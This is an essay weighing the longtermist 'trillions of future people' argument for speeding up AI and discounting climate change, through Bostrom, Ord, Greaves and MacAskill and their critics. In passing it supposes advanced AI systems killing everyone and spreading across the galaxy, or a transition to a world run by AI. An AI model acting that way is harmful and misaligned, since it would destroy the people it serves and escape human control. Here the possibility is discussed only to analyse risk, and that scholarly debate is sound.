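# The "trillions of future people" argument: does the far future justify neglecting present-day risks and climate change?

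## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The "trillions of future people" argument, used in ethics and AI policy, holds that because far more people could live in the future than live today, we should press on with advanced AI and give less weight to the harms people suffer now, including climate change. The moral part of the argument comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. A longtermist choosing between two charities, for instance, would ask what each does for people living a thousand years from now as well as for people living next year. According to The Ethics Centre, an Australian ethics organisation, longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

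The parts of the argument come from different writers, and several of those writers would reject the conclusion. Put together, they run:

1. Future people could number in the trillions or more.
2. Their welfare counts as much as the welfare of people alive today.
3. Advanced AI is part of the route by which those people would come to exist and flourish.
4. Too much caution in the transition period, the years in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, delays that route or blocks it.
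5. Present harms, climate change included, are small by comparison, or AI will solve them.

Therefore caution about AI, and present harms, deserve less weight than they now get.

Premises 1 to 4 concern only caution about AI. The argument extends to climate change only with premise 5, so a person can accept the first four and still want governments to cut carbon emissions quickly.

### Where the trillions come from

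*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) assumes that ten billion people live in each century. On that assumption, the number of future people is ten billion times the number of centuries humanity has left.

| Humanity lasts another | Centuries | Future people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 | 100 billion |
| 10,000 years | 100 | 1 trillion |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 100 trillion |
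| 1 billion years | 10 million | 100 quadrillion |

A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, and the Earth will stay habitable for a billion, by a rough estimate. In Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022), Max Roser calculates the figure of 100 trillion people slightly differently. He assumes 11 billion people alive at any one time, lives of 88 years, and the 800,000 years that remain to humanity if it lasts as long as other mammals. With a population of only one billion, his total is still 9.1 trillion. The result depends far more on how long humanity lasts, which nobody knows, than on population size.

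Longtermists deal with that ignorance by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, for example, has an expected value of £3. Greaves and her co-authors apply the same method to the number of future people. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the full billion years and reaches 100 quadrillion people, which gives an expected 100 trillion. They offer little support for the 0.1% beyond saying that greater confidence in an earlier end would be hubristic. Still, the exact probability matters little, because the expected number would drop below a trillion only if the chance were less than one in 100,000.

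Space settlement raises the figure because it adds energy and time. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reasons that the Sun puts out about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so a fully settled Solar System might support 20 quintillion people per century, or about 10²⁷ lives over 2.5 billion years. Digital minds (conscious minds that run on computers) raise it again because each might need little energy. Newberry assumes that each uses about as much power as a human brain and that together they get 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would support some 140 trillion of them on this planet alone. His overall estimate, which weights the scenarios by their probability, is on the order of 10³⁰ lives. Nick Bostrom's estimates, the earliest from 2003, are higher still.

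Critics find much of this fanciful. Adam Becker, in a passage from his book *More Everything Forever* that the blog post *What do we owe the future, really?* (2026) reproduces, doubts that the population would hold at eight billion for hundreds of thousands of years. He regards human travel to other stars as almost certainly science fiction and the transfer of human minds into computers as probably impossible. Newberry's answer is that even a sceptic ends up with an enormous expectation. He imagines a reader who sees no chance of settlement beyond the Solar System, one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System itself, and a negligible role for digital minds. His model returns 10²⁸ lives for this reader. (Multiplying out his central figures by hand gives something nearer 10²³, a hundred thousand times fewer and still vast.)

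Becker's doubts therefore weaken the arithmetic less than one might expect, provided that expected value is the right way to handle very small chances, which is open to challenge. Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* compares saving one life for certain with a lottery that has a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. Expected value favours the lottery however tiny the chance, which Wilkinson admits seems fanatical.

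### Existential risk

The size of the future matters to the argument because something could cut it off. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The simplest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates the value of slightly reducing such a risk. He uses a deliberately low figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, based on a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change far too small to measure, would then save a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation.

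Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers more than extinction, and premise 4 depends on this broader definition. One of his four classes of existential risk is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the technology or welfare it could have reached. He told the online magazine UnHerd that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow would be another way to lose the future without dying out. If stagnation is a catastrophe comparable to extinction, then a society that avoids dangerous AI by permanently giving up advanced AI still suffers an existential catastrophe. Some advocates of faster AI development rely on this argument.

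### What "count equally" means

Two different claims can support premise 2. One is that it makes no moral difference when people live. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, and asked whether it matters morally that the child does not exist yet. Most people would say that it does not. *Longtermism*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, supports this intuition with a calculation about discount rates, the percentages by which economists reduce the value of benefits for each year they lie in the future. At 3% a year, the suffering of one person today would count as much as the suffering of 16 trillion people a thousand years from now. Economists have good reason to discount money, since money invested today earns a return, but nobody can invest relief from pain in the same way.

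The other claim is that it is good for additional people to exist. On the impersonal view, this is true if their lives are worthwhile, whoever they are, so a couple who have a happy child make the world better by the value of that child's life. On the person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, so curing a sick child does good, but conceiving a happy one is morally neutral. Parfit's glass example doesn't help us choose between these views, because the child will walk through the wood whether or not anyone buries the glass.

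The argument depends on the impersonal view, or something close to it. If caution leads to a smaller future, the missing trillions are people who never come into existence, and on the person-affecting view their absence is no loss. Greaves and her co-authors concede that extinction, too, looks much less bad on that view. They reply that its adherents should be longtermists anyway, since present choices about AI also affect how well people live in the futures where humanity survives. That reply may be enough to defend longtermism, but it doesn't support the claim that a slower start would lose trillions of lives.

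Both views have awkward consequences. Taken strictly, the person-affecting view gives no reason to create a person with a wonderful life rather than a different person whose life is barely worth living. It also complicates the case for climate policy. Small changes in daily behaviour alter which sperm meets which egg, so a better energy policy in 1970 would eventually have led to different people being born. Those now suffering from warming might never have existed under that policy, so they cannot say it would have left them better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The impersonal view leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. The organisation 80,000 Hours leans against the person-affecting view but takes it seriously enough to give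 people already alive some extra weight.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who want to slow AI down rely on premises 1 and 2 at least as much as people who want to speed it up. Roser, who gives the figure of 100 trillion future people, names AI among the risks that frighten him. 80,000 Hours ranks AI with nuclear war and engineered pandemics as one of the biggest extinction threats. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the same premises that a pause has grave risks of its own. The two sides disagree mostly about premises 3 to 5.

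On premise 3, the essay's author holds that settling other star systems, mastering biology and defending the planet against asteroids are far beyond unaided human ability. Without advanced AI, humanity might live on Earth for another 100,000 years, at about the present level of welfare, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ended it. The author estimates that such a future would have perhaps a billionth of the value that was possible, which would make the loss comparable to extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a more defensive reason, which is that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, if its developers succeed in aligning it with human aims. The essay's argument requires that humanity could not manage such things without AI even given many thousands of years.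 This is a stronger claim than that AI would help, which is easy to believe, and the author asserts it more than argues for it.

Premise 4 conflates delaying advanced AI with never building it, which are very different losses. In the stagnation scenario, humanity never builds advanced AI. A ten-year pause is a delay, and the essay's author says only that pauses make stagnation more likely, without estimating how much. Bostrom's 2013 paper gives some reason to think the effect is small. He suggests that progress would level off permanently only if something like a stable global regime blocked new technology, and that over longer periods, something is more likely to break the pattern, for better or worse.

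Some of the loudest calls for faster AI development don't rely on the trillions of future people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical paper that quotes him, treats this as a longtermist claim, but the deaths he lists, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, are near-term. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) explicitly argues for faster AI for the sake of the billions of people now alive, against longtermists who use astronomical numbers to justify delay. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime whom faster medical progress might have saved.

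Barnett also sees a problem with the larger population estimates. If AI systems killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy, the vast future would still happen, with different inhabitants. Anyone who counts digital minds among the trillions has to explain why those future lives would be lost in that outcome. One possible answer is that such systems would not be conscious or would lead bad lives, but population estimates cannot establish either claim.

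Premise 5 claims that present harms are small beside the far future and predicts that AI will solve these problems. The first claim assumes that present harms end with the present, but some last much longer. Greaves and her co-authors list preventing climate change among longtermist causes, because warming could hold back economic growth indefinitely and because extinct species do not return. The prediction about AI is a bet, which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has made about climate change. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts about how dangerous AI is would make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive, since many longtermists regard AI as this century's leading existential risk.

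The main objection to the argument is that it trades real welfare now for speculative gains later. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future humans share with AI, describes the trade as giving up "the concrete social fabric we are tending right now" for a hypothetical number of future people. 80,000 Hours replies that longtermism does not ask anyone to ignore the present generation, and that most people alive today would benefit from preventing an AI disaster or a catastrophic pandemic in the coming decades. Barnett raises the same objection against delay, which he thinks would impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for benefits that would take billions of years to arrive in full.

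## Nick Bostrom's 2003 estimate of what delay costs

Premise 4 treats delay as a loss of future lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much value is lost when a good future begins later than it could have. His figure is enormous, yet he concluded that it gives most longtermists no reason to hurry.

### Lives lost per second

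Trillions of stars are burning with nobody there to use their energy. If humanity is going to settle those stars eventually, each year before settlement begins wastes energy that could have supported people. Bostrom makes two estimates of how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own.

In his cautious estimate, Bostrom assumes that people have ordinary human bodies. He estimates that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars (ten trillion) and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth today. That makes 10²³ people alive at any one time. If each of them lives for about a century, a century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century lasts roughly three billion seconds, so each second of delay means over 10¹³ fewer lives.

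The higher estimate assumes that minds can run on computers. Bostrom borrows an estimate that an advanced civilisation could draw 10⁴² operations per second of computing power from one star, and he puts the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, for a loss of about 10²⁹ lives per second. He does not use a still higher figure, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

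According to Bostrom, a person needn't be a utilitarian to regard this as a loss. They need only accept that one person's welfare matters no less when many other people are happy or when it lies in the future. Anyone who accepts both claims seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology. Even on the cautious estimate, bringing settlement forward by one second would create ten trillion lives, which no ordinary charity could match.

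### Why the same figures favour safety

An existential catastrophe would eliminate the whole future of space settlement, whereas a delay would only shorten it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays people can realistically cause last for years or decades. Bostrom therefore holds that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

Bostrom doesn't show the working, but it is short. Suppose the good future would last a billion years, each year has the same value, v, and delay doesn't change when that future ends.

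- The whole future is worth 1,000,000,000 × v.
- A delay of d years costs d × v.
- One percentage point more chance of getting that future is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × v, which is 10,000,000 × v.

The loss from delay equals the benefit when d is 10 million years. That figure is a minimum, because delay causes a loss only if humanity survives. If the chance of survival were otherwise 50%, the expected loss from each year of delay would be half as large, and the break-even delay would be nearly 20 million years.

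The value of a year, v, appears on both sides and cancels out. The trade-off therefore depends on how long the future lasts, whether a settled year contains ten billion people or 10³⁸.

Ten years is one part in 100 million of a billion years, so by the same arithmetic a ten-year pause would break even if it lowered existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point. Barnett refuses a ten-year pause that would lower the risk by a full percentage point, a million times the break-even amount. His refusal is consistent because he is counting the people now alive.

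Delay also causes a loss that this calculation leaves out. The universe is expanding, and each year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. That is about three galaxies a year, but losing 1% of the total would take 50 million years. These figures assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord reasons that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of ever setting out by one part in 5 billion. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) accordingly rejects what he calls "a grand strategy of haste".

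On the impersonal view, then, the huge numbers are a reason to put safety before speed, which is the opposite of what premise 4 requires. This does not hold if the caution becomes permanent.

However, concern for safety justifies a delay only if the delay lowers the risk. A pause that left the risk unchanged would bring losses and no benefit, and one that raised the risk even slightly would be very bad by the same arithmetic. Barnett doubts that pausing AI would lower the risk much. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that a pause interrupts this process. This is a better argument for speed than the number of future people, because it addresses what would make AI safe. Its weakness is that engineers can learn from a plane crash only because the rest of the world survives it, whereas people would have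 to find a fault that could cause extinction before the accident happened.

### The verdict for people alive today

Bostrom reaches a different conclusion under the person-affecting view. Because of the non-identity problem, the welfare at stake on that view is in practice mostly that of people already alive.

Extinction in 2003 would have cut short some six billion lives by an average of about 40 years. Bostrom regards that as a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who holds the person-affecting view should therefore treat existential risk as very important, but not as the only thing that matters. They might reasonably work on poverty instead if they could do more good there.

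Speed matters on this view if some people alive today could live to enjoy the settled future. Bostrom thought that nobody could confidently put the chance of this below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. Those people could gain perhaps billions of years of life with greatly expanded abilities, but only if they were still alive when the technology came. Anyone who holds this view must then weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he often favours moving quickly.

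This makes it hard to use the "trillions" argument to justify speed, because the moral view that counts those future people favours safety, and the view that gives speed independent weight doesn't count them.

### Moving all progress forward by a year

Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity's future ends on the same date whether or not it starts late. Ord asks what happens without that assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future. He imagines a burst of activity that advances every kind of progress, including technological, moral and institutional, by one year.

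Ord sets out the mathematics more fully in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws a curve whose height at any moment is the value humanity is producing per year, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Making all progress happen a year earlier shifts the curve one year to the left, and the effect on total value depends on what happens at the right-hand end.

To see why, suppose the future lasts only five years and life gets better each year, from a value of 1 to 5.

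| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Progress a year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

In both altered futures, humanity skips the year worth 1. If the end date stays fixed, humanity gains an extra year at the end, worth 6, but if the end comes a year sooner, it gains nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

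For a small shift of δt years, where v₀ is the value of a year now and v_end the value of a year at the end, Ord's formulas are:

- fixed end date: change in total value ≈ (v_end − v₀) × δt
- end date that moves too: change in total value ≈ −v₀ × δt

A delay is the same shift in the opposite direction, so it does good in almost exactly the cases where moving forward does harm.

Some possible ends to humanity, such as the Sun burning out or an asteroid impact, have a date that doesn't depend on how advanced we are. Others depend on what humanity does, including nuclear war, exhausted resources or an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. If advanced AI is the danger, it belongs in the second group, because reaching the technology sooner means reaching the danger sooner. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he isn't arguing that progress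 is bad. He objects that people who defend faster progress rarely ask whether it would bring the end closer. Many economic models leave this question out by assuming that growth continues forever, so faster progress always appears as a gain.

Together, the two formulas imply that the expected change from faster progress is positive whenever q, the probability that the end date is fixed, is greater than v₀ divided by v_end. If the last years will be ten times as good as the present one, any chance above 10% is enough. If they will contain a settled supercluster, with ten trillion times as many people as Earth, a minute chance is enough. The astronomical numbers therefore help to show that faster progress is good, at least for anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by huge values.

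Bostrom's figures don't show that faster progress is better than safety. The gain from speeding up progress depends on how much value the future holds per year but not on how many years it lasts, while the gain from lowering existential risk depends on both. Bostrom's loss per second can therefore be very large and still matter little compared with the risk of extinction. For a future of a million years, Ord estimates that moving everything forward by a year would be worth about as much as raising humanity's chance of surviving the near future by one in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, since a one-year advance in everything might take as much effort as a full year's work by everyone alive.

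Advocates of faster AI could object that AI might permanently raise the pace of progress, not just put humanity a year ahead. Ord calls such a permanent increase a speed-up, and its value does grow with the length of the future, provided that the end date is fixed and the final years are better than average. But the effect of building AI sooner has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably brought forward a change that was coming anyway. If advanced AI is also coming anyway, building it sooner only brings progress forward by a fixed amount of time, and the value of doing so doesn't grow with the length of the future.

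### Replies from defenders of progress

One way to avoid this conclusion is to discount the future, so that a good year is worth more simply because it comes sooner. At a discount rate of 3% a year, if survival is otherwise almost certain, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about four months, rather than 10 million years.

The same discount rate also removes almost all the weight of the trillions of future people. At 3% a year, an endless future at a constant level of welfare is worth only about 33 years of that welfare. Someone who discounts heavily enough to prefer speed therefore can't justify it by the benefit to people living thousands of years from now. In the Forethought essay, Ord describes such a case for progress as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Not all defenders of growth want to discount. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for giving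 the longer term greater weight, according to Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019).

Another reply is that nobody can know enough to use a model like this. The view is common in progress studies, a movement that studies how science, technology and the economy advance and how to speed them up. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* summarises the reaction to longtermism there as "You have absolutely no idea what the long-term future holds". Barnett makes a similar point with housing policy, where researchers have plenty of data and still disagree about effects 20 years ahead. He says that anyone who favours delay for the sake of the far future must show that the delay would have a lasting and predictable effect, and not merely postpone a transition to a world run by AI.

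I find this reply stronger than the appeal to discounting, but it still doesn't justify premise 4. If the far future is too uncertain to justify caution, it can't justify haste either, which leaves only the case for speed on behalf of people alive today. Uncertainty also weakens claims about extinction less than it weakens most forecasts. We can't predict how a housing law will affect the year 3000, but if nobody is left alive next century, we can fairly safely predict that there will be no people in 3000.

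Defenders of progress can also say that technology protects us. For instance, developing asteroid defences sooner might lengthen the future as well as improve it. Ord accepts the logic but thinks that natural threats to human survival are small and that progress seems to be adding larger ones. He is more open to advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as defensive technology or better institutions. That would support choosing carefully what to accelerate, and might mean slowing other technologies down.

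### The assumptions behind the numbers

When Bostrom calls future lives "lost", he assumes that a life that never begins is a loss, which people who hold the person-affecting view reject. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has suggested that the argument can do without this assumption. His version, in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, rests on how well people will live if humanity survives into the distant future. Like the reply from Greaves and her co-authors, it gives a reason to take care over the long-run future, but not to count a late start as trillions of lives lost.

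Settlement may also be impossible. Bostrom simply supposes that a star could support ten billion people, and his higher estimate depends on computers that nobody has built. Ord notes that a spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to last for millions of years, then slow down and found a settlement, which would be especially hard with human passengers. But population cancels out when delay is compared with risk, so the comparison doesn't depend on space settlement. If humanity stayed on Earth for the billion years it remains habitable, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth 10 million years of delay.

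Assuming a shorter future changes the result far more. If humanity could expect only a million years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 10,000 years of delay. If it could expect a thousand years, the same cut would be worth only ten, so a decade's pause would have to reduce the risk substantially to be worthwhile. How long a future we can expect depends partly on whether existential risk persists from century to century, a question David Thorstad takes up in his recalculation.

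The last assumption is that value adds up without limit, so that twice as many happy people are always twice as good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests this assumption by imagining a society of a hundred billion people, all free and wonderfully happy. Most of us would not accept a 99.9% chance of that society's painless extinction in exchange for a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that value might have an upper limit and that this society is already close to it.

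A ceiling on how good the future can be would weaken the case for speed further. If a long good future gets close to the maximum anyway, losing its first few decades would barely reduce its value, while extinction would still remove nearly all of it. But Forethought finds serious problems with the idea. A ceiling would make the right choice today depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on other planets. There also seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, since a world of suffering ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Even a tiny chance of a vast, miserable future could then outweigh every good one, and humanity's survival would no longer be clearly desirable.

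Forethought mainly objects to Bostrom's move from "safety matters more than speed" to the rule "Minimize existential risk!". In its example, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but would make society more authoritarian and every future year 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, but under Bostrom's rule, we should still create it. A longtermist therefore has to consider what kind of future a safety measure would leave behind, as well as how much risk it would remove. This objection doesn't restore the case for haste. Forethought's list of ways to improve the long-run future includes international agreements that change the timing of advanced AI, so that people have longer to deliberate before making decisions that may be irreversible.

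## Greaves and MacAskill's case for putting the far future first

Premise 5 includes the claim that present harms are small beside the far future. The academic work that comes closest to supporting it is a paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who released it in September 2019 and heavily revised it in June 2021. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) then published it as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. The 2019 and 2021 versions differ on how far we may disregard the present, and critics sometimes confuse the two.

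### What is best and what we ought to do

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define strong longtermism as the claim that the most important thing about what we do today is how it affects the far future, which they take to begin about a hundred years from now. They defend one claim about which options are best and another about what we ought to do.

Axiological strong longtermism is a claim about which options are best in the most important decisions people face today. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in these decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does far more good there than in the next hundred years. They have three decisions in mind: how a society spends money that could go to any cause, how a private donor does the same, and how someone chooses a career.

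This claim is only a comparison. Greaves and MacAskill say they don't think the benefits of saving thousands of children from malaria are small in absolute terms, but they think the same money could do many times more good elsewhere.

Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that in these decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future. It needs its own argument, because people aren't always obliged to do the most good they can. In a chapter written with Thornley, Greaves and MacAskill imagine a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond for her football. Her joy might outweigh the damage to the passer-by's clothes, but most of us would still let the passer-by refuse, unless the child were drowning.

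Greaves and MacAskill think that choices about the far future resemble the drowning case. Their argument runs:

1. Suppose the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small, and the choice breaks no serious moral constraint, such as the rule against killing innocent people. Then we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions we face today meet these conditions.
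3. So in those decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that if the options that are close to best overall are also the ones that do most for the far future, we ought to choose one of them.

### Lives saved per $100

To show that the far future offers more, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark for what money can do now. Bednets protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average.

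The value of reducing an extinction risk depends on how many people would live if humanity survived. Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from Newberry, and these range from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Because the range is so wide, the largest scenario a person considers possible dominates the expected number of lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives by itself. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, then repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure excludes space settlement and digital minds.

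Their asteroid example has the firmest evidence:

- The chance that an undetected asteroid at least 10 km wide hits Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million.
- They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone.
- They assume that advance warning would let us cut this danger by 5%, by deflecting the asteroid or stockpiling food.
- Multiplied together, these figures mean that finding the remaining asteroids would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion.
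- The search would cost at most $1.2 billion, or 12 million lots of $100.

If the future holds 10²⁴ people, reducing extinction risk by 1 in 300 billion saves about 3.3 trillion lives in expectation, or roughly 300,000 lives for each $100 spent. The table compares this with Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for pandemics and AI.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
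|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-future benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the two larger population estimates, all three long-term projects beat bednets. On the smallest, only AI safety does, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is low compared with the expert estimates they cite, mostly between 1% and 10%. They also suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, but this figure is their own guess.

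If we accept these AI figures, the argument hardly requires trillions of future people. Spending on AI safety would save as many lives per dollar as bednets if the future held only 25 billion people, or two and a half centuries' worth at ten billion per century. Even if we counted only the eight billion people alive now, and assumed the catastrophe would kill them all, $100 would save 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve. If we reject the AI figures, the case for strong longtermism depends on the larger population estimates, which assume space settlement, digital minds or a very long stay on Earth. It also depends on humanity surviving later dangers, which David Thorstad doubts.

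### Ignoring the first hundred years

In the introduction to the September 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill write that when we evaluate actions, we can often "simply ignore all the effects" in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Critics quote this sentence against longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill qualify the claim with "in the first instance" and add that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

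In the paper, this describes a shortcut for shortlisting options, though out of context it sounds like permission not to care about anyone now alive. Suppose the most good we could do in the next hundred years is worth 10 units, and the most we could do for the far future is worth 100. One option achieves the full 100 in the far future and does nothing for the present. To beat it, another option needs more than 100 in total. At most 10 can come from the near future, so more than 90 must come from the far future. We can therefore discard every option worth less than 90 in the far future without checking what it does for people today, and use near-term effects to choose among the rest.

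The shortcut works only if no option does significant harm in the near term, an assumption Greaves and MacAskill make in passing. Suppose the option worth 100 units in the far future also does 50 units of harm to people now, for a total of 50. A harmless option worth 60 in the far future would be better, but the shortcut eliminates it because it falls below 90. We can't know whether it is safe to ignore near-term effects until we have checked them for harm. Even by the paper's own reasoning, then, the sentence doesn't justify hurting people now for the sake of the future.

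The June 2021 version drops the sentence and the idea of ignoring a thousand years. It also narrows strong longtermism from "a wide class of decision situations" in 2019 to the most important ones. It compares bednets with the best we can do for the far future "without net near-future harm", so the assumption about harm is now part of the argument. Greaves and MacAskill still think the far future may matter most in a much wider range of choices, but they call this "far from obvious".

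Greaves and MacAskill kept the idea behind that sentence. In their chapter with Thornley, also from 2021, they say that what we expect our actions to achieve in the short run "should not weigh heavily in our decision-making". They add that short-term effects matter mainly because of the long-term effects they lead to. This is milder than telling readers to ignore a century of effects, but it still implies that the main reason to prevent a famine is its effect on later generations, a reason few people who work on famine relief would recognise as their own.

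The published chapter keeps the central thesis. Greaves and Tarsney quote its definition of strong longtermism in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, and it matches the 2021 definition.

### Fanaticism

Long-term projects usually offer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people they could have saved will die.

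Philosophers call a willingness to take such gambles fanaticism. If we accept it, the possibility of a large enough future can outweigh any good we might do now, however unlikely that future is. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and they offer two replies.

The alternatives to fanaticism are also hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles. For example, the first might save 1,000 lives for certain, with each later gamble doubling the number of lives and lowering the chance of saving them by 1% of its previous value. Saving 2,000 people with a 99% chance seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and each later step looks like an equally good trade. But after about 2,750 steps, the chance of saving anyone is down to one in a trillion. To reject that last gamble however large the prize, we must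 either hold that at some point no increase in the number of lives could make up for a slight fall in probability, which seems far too timid, or say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

This argument shows that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but so does accepting it. I don't think the series gives us enough reason to let the 1,000 people die. Greaves and MacAskill are also tentative, and describe research on decision theories that avoid fanaticism as "embryonic".

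They also reply that the probabilities in the case for longtermism aren't so small. Wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bike ride guards against a roughly one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody calls that fanatical. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

That reply works for AI safety if we trust the estimate. It doesn't work for asteroids, where spending $1.2 billion lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 in 300 billion. It is also much weaker for individuals. A $10,000 donation to AI safety has a hundred-thousandth of the effect of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by only one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this may be too small to escape the objection to relying on minute probabilities. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, also suggest that the standard case may be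 more robust for institutions than for individuals.

### Cluelessness

Another objection is that we can't tell which actions help the far future. Even a shopping trip can change who meets whom, which children are born and what happens centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that for trivial choices these unknown effects plausibly cancel out, since as far as we know, going shopping is no more likely than staying at home to lead to a future dictator. They argue that funding AI safety is different because it aims at a particular result, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

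The answer depends heavily on that last judgement. Suppose that $1 billion of spending has a 51% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is a fiftieth of the paper's estimate. Even with only 10¹⁴ future people, that is two lives saved per $100, or 80 times what bednets achieve. If we swap the two probabilities, the same $100 leads to an expected loss of two lives. No evidence we have could detect this change of two percentage points, but it is enough to make an excellent donation harmful.

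One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to know whether a donation will help. In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill suggested that a philanthropist could make advanced AI safer by funding work at OpenAI. The company has since become one of the leading developers of advanced AI. An early donation might have paid for valuable safety research or hastened the development of dangerous systems, and we still can't say which effect would have been larger.

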